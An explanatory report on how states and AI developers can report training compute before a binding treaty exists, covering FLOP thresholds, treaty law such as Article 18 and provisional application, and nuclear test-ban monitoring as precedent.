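# Reporting AI Training Compute Before Binding Law Exists

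## Reporting rules before binding law: the basic ideas

Compute reporting means telling a government, another state or the public how much computation went into an AI model, or will go into one. Governments and researchers are interested in it because the most capable models have tended to need the most computation, which is done in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. A treaty could make such reports compulsory, but treaties are slow because diplomats have to agree on a text, governments have to sign it and legislatures often have to approve it. AI models change a good deal in the meantime. The practical question is what states and developers can report, and what others can check, while no treaty binds them.

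### Training compute and thresholds

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these parameters. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data from a huge collection. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good answers and training adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It also uses computation but does not change the parameters.

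Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP (1e26 in computer notation) is 1 followed by 26 zeros.

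An AI chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that sustains 40 per cent of that speed in practice performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. Both figures are outside estimates, not declarations by the developers.

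A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, such as a duty to report. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals and found that they vary widely. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting requirements for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge proposes 10²³, and Robert Trager and colleagues propose 10²⁴. Bilge would also prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used slightly less compute than this limit and Grok 4 used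 about twenty times the limit, so a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only Grok 4.

The argument for counting compute rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as training compute grows. More capable models may also be more dangerous, so a compute threshold can serve as what Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call an "initial filter", which identifies models that deserve a closer look without determining whether they are dangerous. Compute is also easier to measure than the alternatives. Scholefield and colleagues report that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data and that model architecture is hard to express as a number.

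Critics such as Sara Hooker argue that scaling laws are empirical regularities that could fail, which makes compute an unreliable proxy for risk. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise its thresholds. Both intervals are shorter than the years a treaty can wait for ratification, so the threshold in its text may have lost much of its meaning before it binds anyone.

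### How a treaty becomes binding

A treaty normally passes through four steps: negotiation, signature, ratification and entry into force. Delegates first agree on the text, including what it covers and how the parties will check on one another. A government then signs the treaty to endorse the text and signal that it intends to proceed. When a state ratifies the treaty, it formally tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. Most states need approval at home first. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty becomes binding on its parties when it enters into force. The text sets the condition for this, typically a minimum number of ratifications or, between two states, an exchange of documents confirming that both have ratified.

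The ratification gap is the time between signature and entry into force. Its length varies widely. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, entered into force about two months after it was signed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force. Some agreements have no gap, because governments can agree that signature alone binds them, and American presidents conclude many binding agreements without a Senate vote.

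In a hypothetical case, State A and State B have signed but not ratified an agreement to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The case adapts one that Mark Daley set out in War on the Rocks in August 2026, in which the United States and China agree to declare runs above "a specified quantity of computation" and prohibit any such run that goes undeclared or unmonitored. In Daley's version, national law binds laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters, which must keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and can request access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and the missing ratifications are additions to his case. A and B could each pass the national law at once, but until the agreement enters into force, the secretariat may not exist and neither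 state has a treaty right to enter the other's data centres.

### Norms, political commitments, domestic laws and treaty duties

Suppose a company in State A starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nobody tells State B. How serious that is depends on the kind of rule in place.

If the agreement had entered into force, State A would be in breach of a treaty duty. State B could demand that A correct the breach, and could use any remedies that the agreement and general international law allow. During the ratification gap, the duty to declare does not yet bind A, although signing the agreement creates a narrower legal duty.

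A domestic law instead creates obligations between a state and the companies under its jurisdiction. If A's parliament requires developers to report large runs to a national regulator, a company that fails to report one has broken the law and A can penalise it. State B has no claim, and will learn of a run only if A chooses to pass the report on. A state can adopt domestic rules long before a treaty exists, and can revoke them without the other state's consent, as the United States did with Executive Order 14110.

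A and B might instead have made a political commitment by issuing a joint statement in which they promise to declare large runs and make clear that they do not intend a legal obligation. A government that breaks such a commitment loses credibility and perhaps the other side's cooperation, but no court or treaty body can enforce it. Companies make such promises too. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that six firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted on 3 December under their voluntary accord with the White House. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. This wording is typical of voluntary commitments. None of the listed milestones concerns training compute.

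A norm is a shared expectation about conduct and, unlike a political commitment, may have no identifiable authors or date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all published results of tests for some dangerous capabilities alongside their models, and a leading developer that stopped would now draw criticism even where no rule required the tests. If enough developers announced their large training runs in advance, staying silent might come to look suspicious in the same way. State B could then complain that State A's company had behaved badly, even if it could not point to a broken promise.

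The categories overlap in practice. A norm can become a promise and then a law. Daley's regime would need both a treaty between the states and domestic law, because a treaty does not by itself make a private laboratory keep records.

### Why reporting tends to come before limits

A reporting duty restricts a developer less than a limit does. Under the agreement between A and B, a company that declares a run of 10²⁷ FLOP may go ahead with it. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but still thinks it useful, because it makes surprises less harmful without obliging either side to stop. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 likewise required reports above its threshold but set no ceiling.

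Enforcing a limit also requires records that nobody has at the outset. Governments would have to know which developers train near the limit and in which data centres, how each developer counts its operations, and whether the totals are plausible given the chips on site. A few years of declarations would supply much of this information. They would also reveal disputes over counting before losing one could force a developer to cancel a training run.

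A binding limit can come before reporting rules, as it did with the 1963 test ban. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. It prohibited the other kinds without a preliminary period of declarations because states could look for those tests with their own instruments. Training runs are probably closer to the underground case. A large data centre is visible from above, but an outsider cannot readily see whether its machines are being used for commercial products, permitted research or intelligence work.

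Reporting also carries risks that may lead states to refuse even this limited step. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses to it. Records of chip use could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Even totals alone, reported over time, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better tools. If a government believes that a large enough lead in AI would be decisive and lasting, giving rivals advance warning means giving up part of that advantage, and the state that is ahead has little reason to join. Daley assumes that both sides want to avoid surprise more than they want to conceal, but he says he has not shown this.

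### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force in early December 2026 appears to require any state to report a training run. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no compute threshold, so ratifying it would not create such a requirement. The United States and China have a dialogue, an agreed channel for reporting incidents and some spoken understandings, but neither government has announced anything that mentions training compute. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of the September trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", its term for AI, with a next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for reporting incidents. The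 Chinese State Council issued a nearly identical text, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) shows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a formal session or the Shenzhen talks replaced it.

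The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. An unwritten understanding like this is among the weakest kinds of political commitment. A promise to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would at least set a numerical threshold.

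Few specialists had expected more. Before the September talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) advised against hoping for a treaty and proposed smaller steps, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a regular working group. The two governments have since agreed to set up the line. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also expects layered confidence-building measures, built up over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty, largely for administrative reasons. An earlier AI dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not survive the change of administration in Washington, although Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed later in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The officials who ran the dialogue had neither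 technical capacity in advanced AI nor authority over it, and in both countries the bodies that can evaluate models are still mostly separate from those that can give orders. If State A and State B were the United States and China, no single office in the government receiving a declaration of a large run would clearly be responsible for both assessing it and acting on it.

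## What a state owes after signing a treaty and before ratifying it

Signing their agreement to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP places only a narrow duty on State A and State B until they ratify it. They can take on more obligations by applying the treaty early or by making binding promises outside it. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980).

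Many states, including the United States and France, have never joined the Convention. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson 2019) counted 116 parties. China has been a party since 1997. Lawyers generally treat the Convention's principles as customary international law, which binds states because they follow its rules and regard them as legally required. The US government accepts this for "many of the provisions" but does not specify which. A former senior American official told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate had withheld consent to the Convention partly because its rule that signature alone creates obligations would reduce the Senate's power to approve or refuse them. If A and B were the United States and China, they might disagree about whether that rule binds both of them.

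### When the duty begins and ends

Article 18 requires a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". The object and purpose is what the treaty as a whole is for. The duty begins when a state signs a treaty subject to ratification, and it continues if the state ratifies before the treaty is in force. An early draft of the article also covered states that were still negotiating, but the diplomats at Vienna removed that part. A and B would therefore have owed each other nothing under Article 18 while they were negotiating.

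A signatory that has not ratified can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed", a term the Convention does not define. Carlson argues that the passage of time is not enough by itself. He would ask whether the delay is frustrating the treaty's purpose and whether the treaty has become less relevant. A compute treaty could lose relevance quickly. Suppose State A ratifies, State B waits four years, and better algorithms make the treaty's compute threshold obsolete in that time. State A could then argue that the delay has released it, although no ruling establishes that an obsolete threshold is enough.

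The best-known case of a signatory ending its duty concerns the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it on 31 December 2000 under President Clinton. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official in the next administration, wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. People often call this "unsigning", although the letter did not erase the signature. *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (Gragl and Fitzmaurice, 2019) cites this letter and a 2009 Russian decree that ordered a similar notice for the Energy Charter Treaty. Even a state that has ratified a treaty may be able to leave before the treaty binds it. The paper also cites Malaysia, which withdrew from the Rome Statute in the spring of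 2019, weeks before it would have entered into force for Malaysia.

B can therefore rely on Article 18 only as long as A chooses to remain a signatory. But A must make its exit clear, and a letter like Bolton's would be a useful warning to B that A may be planning something the agreement would have required it to declare.

### What counts as defeating a treaty

Gragl and Fitzmaurice call Article 18 one of the Convention's most opaque provisions, because it leaves open both what breaches it and what follows from a breach. Lawyers have proposed several tests for a breach. Under the narrowest, a state breaches Article 18 only if its act makes the treaty impossible for anyone to perform, as when A signs a treaty to return a painting to B and then burns the painting. Under a broader test, borrowed from the law on reservations, a state breaches it by damaging an element so essential that the treaty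 loses its reason for existing. Jan Klabbers, a scholar of treaty law, proposed in 2001 to look for manifest intent, meaning whether the state was evidently trying to undermine what it had signed.

Little case law settles how widely to read the duty in Article 18. In *Megalidis v Turkey* (1928), Turkey had seized a Greek national's property after signing the Treaty of Lausanne but before it came into force. The tribunal read the duty widely, holding that signatories must do nothing that might impair the operation of the treaty's clauses. The European Court of Justice drew a more careful line in *Inter-Environnement Wallonie*, a 1997 case about EU directives. It held that member states need not carry out a directive before its deadline, but must not meanwhile take measures likely to seriously compromise its result. EU law is a separate system, but the distinction suits Article 18 well, since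 a signatory need not perform the treaty early but must not defeat its purpose.

No court appears to have applied Article 18 to AI, so the answers for A and B come from applying these tests and are not settled law. They also depend on a further assumption that, when the agreement enters into force, each state must submit a baseline declaration listing its runs above the threshold over the previous two years and must keep the computer logs that support the totals.

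First, suppose A's national regulator learns that a company is training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and does not tell B. This is probably not a breach, because A can send the figure later, the logs still exist, and treating silence as a violation would make A perform a treaty it has not ratified. B could argue that the agreement exists to give advance warning, which a late report cannot do, but missing one warning does not prevent the agreement from providing later ones. B would have a better case if A accepted B's reports for a year and sent none of its own, because that pattern could be evidence of intent.

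Of the three acts, the most plausible breach is A's government ordering a state laboratory to delete its logs a month before ratification. A could not then produce the evidence for its baseline declaration, and the timing suggests intent. A could still argue that chip inventories and electricity records might allow a rough reconstruction, which would make the declaration less accurate but still possible. It could also argue that the laboratory routinely deletes old logs to save storage, or that the agreement is mainly about future runs and the baseline is a secondary clause. A preamble that named the baseline as a purpose would make this last argument much harder.

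The two tests differ most on the third act. A's defence ministry secretly starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and plans to finish it before the agreement enters into force. The agreement would prohibit such an undeclared run, but the prohibition does not bind A yet, and A could still declare every later run. On the narrow test there is probably no breach. On the broader one, B could argue that the agreement's whole purpose is to prevent surprise, and that a secret run ten times the threshold, timed to avoid the agreement, defeats that purpose. A would answer that the agreement sets no ceiling, so a run of any size would be lawful if declared. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agreed that a nuclear explosion would defeat the purpose of the test-ban treaty, but that treaty bans the explosion itself, whereas this agreement would prohibit only keeping the run secret.

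A and B could settle much of this in advance by listing, in the treaty or in a joint statement at signature, the acts they would regard as defeating it. Deleting logs would clearly belong on the list, since a state can keep its logs without revealing anything to the other side.

### Agreeing to apply a treaty early

Under Article 25, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains how this works. It was written by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention's text. The Guide is not binding, and the UN General Assembly (2021) only took note of it and encouraged its dissemination, but it is the most complete account of the practice. Most treaties that states have applied provisionally are bilateral. The European Union and the United Kingdom,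 for example, applied their trade agreement provisionally from 1 January to 30 April 2021.

The treaty itself can provide for provisional application, or the states can agree on it separately, for instance in another treaty or an exchange of letters. One state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but the Commission says the others must expressly accept this and that failure to object is not enough. The Commission's own example fits this rule poorly. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on the subject, and the Commission records only that neither the other parties nor the organisation that administers the convention objected. If A wanted to start alone, it would be safer to obtain B's written acceptance.

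Provisional application creates a legally binding obligation, unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks it is internationally responsible. Unlike a treaty in force, it is not subject to some rules of treaty law, including the usual procedures for ending a treaty. States can also apply only some of the clauses provisionally. The Commission mentions clauses that set up monitoring bodies, which can then begin work before ratification. A and B could apply the duty to declare runs and set up the joint secretariat, but delay access to data centres until both legislatures have approved the treaty.

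Such an arrangement makes the three acts easier to judge. If the reporting clause applies provisionally, A breaches it by skipping a report or starting an undeclared run. Deleting the logs is also a breach if A and B included the record-keeping clause in the arrangement. Otherwise, B has to rely on Article 18 and its competing tests, so the record-keeping clause should be among the first to apply.

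A state can easily end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission also accepts other grounds, such as a serious breach by another state. It deliberately set no standard notice period, so unless the treaty provides for one, provisional application may end as soon as the notice arrives. Duties that arose earlier survive, so A would still owe a report that had fallen due, but it could give notice one day and start an undeclared run the next. A large run can take about 100 days, so a six-month notice period would oblige A to declare any run it started soon after giving notice. It would also give B time to react to the notice.

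Legislatures have reason to be wary of provisional application. The Commission stresses that it is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures, but once a government has agreed to it, the state cannot use its own law as an excuse for not performing. The agreement remains valid even if the official who made it lacked authority under domestic law, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. States can protect themselves by writing domestic limits into the agreement, as some European free trade agreements do with the phrase "if its constitutional requirements permit". In the Yukos case, much depended on the wording of such a limit.

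### The Yukos dispute

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, on 17 December 1994 and never ratified it. Under Article 45, signatories apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this is "not inconsistent" with their constitution, laws or regulations. The Russian state later pursued the oil company Yukos for large tax debts and sold its main production unit. In 2005, the company's majority shareholders brought arbitration claims under the treaty. Russia replied that it had never agreed to arbitrate such claims, because its domestic law did not allow them to be arbitrated.

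The outcome depended on what had to be consistent with Russian law. In 2009 the arbitrators found that Russian law permitted provisional application in general, so the whole treaty applied, including the arbitration clause. In 2014 they awarded the shareholders just over 50 billion dollars. The District Court of The Hague, which could review the awards because the arbitration had its legal seat there, instead compared the treaty with Russian law clause by clause. It found that the arbitration clause conflicted with Russian law and set the awards aside in 2016. The Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020, holding that a clause is excluded only if domestic law forbids applying that clause provisionally. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this interpretation in 2021 and, in October 2025, dismissed Russia's final appeal, which concerned other issues.

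Russia's 2009 notice that it would not become a party did not help it, because the treaty continues to protect for 20 years any investments made during provisional application. The Commission's Guide cites Article 45 as an example of a limit drawn from domestic law but does not say which reading is correct.

A and B would face the same problem if they agreed to apply their treaty early "to the extent consistent with domestic law" and A's trade secrets law barred officials from passing a company's compute totals to a foreign government. A would owe B a report about that company under the arbitrators' approach, but not under the District Court's. The Commission advises states to make any limit sufficiently clear, which here would mean naming the clauses that apply at once and any domestic laws that restrict them.

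### Promises that bind and promises that do not

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 series would be France's last in the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept them or give anything in return. The Court therefore saw no need to decide whether the tests were lawful.

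The textbook chapter *Treaties* argues that the Court was wrong to find that France had meant to make a legally binding promise. The Court has since been cautious. In 1986 a chamber of the Court declined to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding. He had told journalists that Mali would accept a mediation commission's findings in its border dispute with Burkina Faso. The chamber reasoned partly that nothing had prevented the two states from concluding an ordinary agreement. A and B have a signed agreement awaiting ratification, so a court applying this reasoning might conclude that a president who wanted to be bound would have ratified it or agreed to apply it provisionally.

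Clear wording would help to overcome that doubt. Carlson suggests that a group of states could coordinate binding declarations under an international framework, and two states could do the same. A's president might announce at the United Nations that A "undertakes, as a matter of international law," to notify B 30 days before any run above 10²⁶ FLOP starts on its own territory. A would then break a legal promise if it started such a run without notice. The promise would probably not cover deleting old logs, because courts read such promises narrowly. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

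If the two governments make only a political commitment to share information about large training runs, B has no legal claim based on that commitment for any of the three acts. Article 18 would still apply to the signed treaty.

### Why none of this binds a company directly

The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements between states. The International Law Commission's earlier *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* had the same restriction, though the Commission added that it took no view on the legal nature of other kinds of agreement. A private developer in state A therefore owes state B nothing under Article 18, nor does it owe anything under provisional application or a presidential declaration unless A turns these into domestic law.

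This matters most for the logs. International law attributes to A the acts of its ministries and agencies, and those of a company acting on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that deletes its logs under an ordinary retention policy is doing neither, so the deletion is not attributed to A. B might object that A should have stopped the company, but Article 18 requires a state to refrain from certain acts, and it is doubtful whether it also requires a state to pass a law restraining others. The records most useful for a baseline could therefore be lost between signature and ratification without anyone breaking international law. A can prevent this by requiring developers to keep records under domestic law. Otherwise, B has to rely on whatever the company has promised.

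### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on AI is an example of a treaty that states have signed but not yet ratified. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union is not a member state, so all three of those are still missing.

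The database shows no renunciation by any signatory. On the usual view of Article 18, the United States and the other signatories must therefore avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, but a large training run seems unlikely to do that. The convention has no compute threshold and no duty to declare training runs. The reports that parties must make to one another cover the measures they have taken to carry out the convention. Its scope also leaves out much of what a compute treaty would have to cover. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which is the stage at which most large training runs take place.

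The convention reaches private companies only through the measures each party takes domestically. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The European Union declared that it would apply the principles to private actors through its AI Act, which sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer in the European Union has duties linked to training compute, but they come from the Act and would exist even if the convention never entered into force.

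## Treaties that were observed and verified before they entered into force

The closest precedents for State A and State B come from nuclear arms control, where governments have observed several treaties before they became binding. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, is still not in force, yet its signatories have built a worldwide system to monitor compliance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a numerical limit, as a compute threshold does, and the United States and the Soviet Union observed it for more than 14 years before it became binding.

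### Why the test ban is still not in force

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), negotiators chose the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. According to Carlson, key states wanted to keep the treaty from taking effect until every country capable of a nuclear test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. The United States proposed a waiver that would have let a majority of ratifying states, once the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had ratified, call a conference to decide whether to bring the treaty into force without the rest. Britain did not support a waiver, and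 the final text has none.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Aust, Asada and colleagues also counted nine in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2008). Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia's revocation returned the count to nine. In all, 179 states have ratified, most recently Tonga in July 2026, but Tonga's ratification does not bring the treaty closer to entering into force because Tonga is not one of the 44.

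The rule also gives a veto to states whose ratification would add little. Carlson notes that 35 of the 44, including Egypt and Iran, had already renounced nuclear weapons, and therefore nuclear tests, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He considered several ways around the rule, including a replacement treaty, an amendment and a resolution by the ratifying states declaring the CTBT in force. He judged them unrealistic because each would need consensus among the ratifying states.

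A treaty between A and B needs both to ratify it. If they opened it to other states, it would be better to require ratification only from the few where very large training runs can take place, and to include a waiver.

### How the signatories built the monitoring system anyway

On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories adopted a resolution that set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that a state becomes a member by signing the treaty. (CTBTO stands for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, a name the Commission already uses although the organisation itself will not exist until the treaty enters into force.) Aust and colleagues trace the Commission's unusually wide powers to Article IV, which requires the verification system to be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters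 into force. The signatories therefore had to build most of the system before then. A and B could write the same requirement into their agreement, which would give their joint secretariat work from the day of signature.

The International Monitoring System is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified at the end of 2025, or 91 per cent of the planned total.

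The Commission's secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 and a budget of 139 million dollars for that year. Its budgets since 1997 total about 3.15 billion dollars. About 18 per cent of this went to installing and upgrading the stations, and about 60 per cent to other verification work, such as running the stations and analysing the data.

The stations send their data to an International Data Centre in Vienna, which passes on the data and its own analyses to every signatory, including those that have not ratified. The United States and China receive the same information as France. National warning centres can also use the data to issue faster tsunami alerts. These benefits give a government a reason to sign and to keep paying even if its legislature will not ratify.

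The arrangement still depends on goodwill. According to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*, states have no legal duty under the treaty to send station data until it is in force. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement or arrangement with the Commission about their stations. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* reports that four Russian sites went offline in August 2019, days after a mysterious explosion. Funding is another weak point. A signatory that falls a year behind on its dues can lose its vote, and The Washington Times (2007) reported that this had happened to the United States, which then owed 38 million dollars and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget. The Commission has now frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms, and the EU has expressed concern about the effect on station upkeep.

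### What the network has detected

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have declared nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them has signed it. The network detected all six North Korean tests, according to CTBTO (2026). The first, in October 2006, released less energy than 1,000 tonnes of TNT (one kiloton). The network was then far from complete, but its seismic stations registered the explosion, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada collected traces of radioactive xenon. The gas was important evidence because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear. The network recorded a clear seismic signal from the second test, in 2009, but found no radioactive xenon.

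The system can now detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world, although its designers had aimed for only 1,000 tonnes. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, so some banned tests are too small for the network to identify reliably. The treaty's other tools are meant for these tests, and include a procedure for asking a state to explain a suspicious event and, as a last resort, an on-site inspection by an international team. Inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force.

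The Commission has to rehearse inspections instead. In November 2026 it held a large exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Robert Floyd, the Commission's executive secretary, described it to Kommersant's Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The organisers invented a suspected test and placed physical evidence in the landscape. One group played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection.

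### Russia's withdrawal and the accusation against China

Russia revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. It remained a signatory and continued its technical cooperation. A month later it completed the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory, and Floyd said in November 2026 that Russia was still running them and sending the data to Vienna.

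The United States has threatened the ban more directly. It had observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing since 1992, but on 30 October 2025 President Trump said that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Putin warned that Russia would respond to a full American test with its own. By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), although the association's director, Daryl Kimball, believed the White House was still exploring its options.

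In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of having conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The official said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield from decoupling is a factor of 70, in salt. American scientists estimated a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, where China has tested, so a 300-tonne explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. China called the accusation groundless.

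Outside evidence could not settle the matter. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the 500-tonne level and it could not determine their cause. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the estimated locations are more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that one signal had features consistent with both an explosion and an earthquake, and that it could "not confirm or refute" the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. Inspectors could have looked for physical evidence on the ground, but no state yet has the right to request an inspection.

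States could close some of this gap without ratification. Kimball recalls that his association and other experts proposed voluntary transparency measures at test sites in 2005, and that some states dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The three states have not adopted such a scheme, and it would be of little use unless they did so before a dispute.

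### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it was to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side had ratified the treaty by that date, but both said they would observe the limit. The treaty was still stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan years, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

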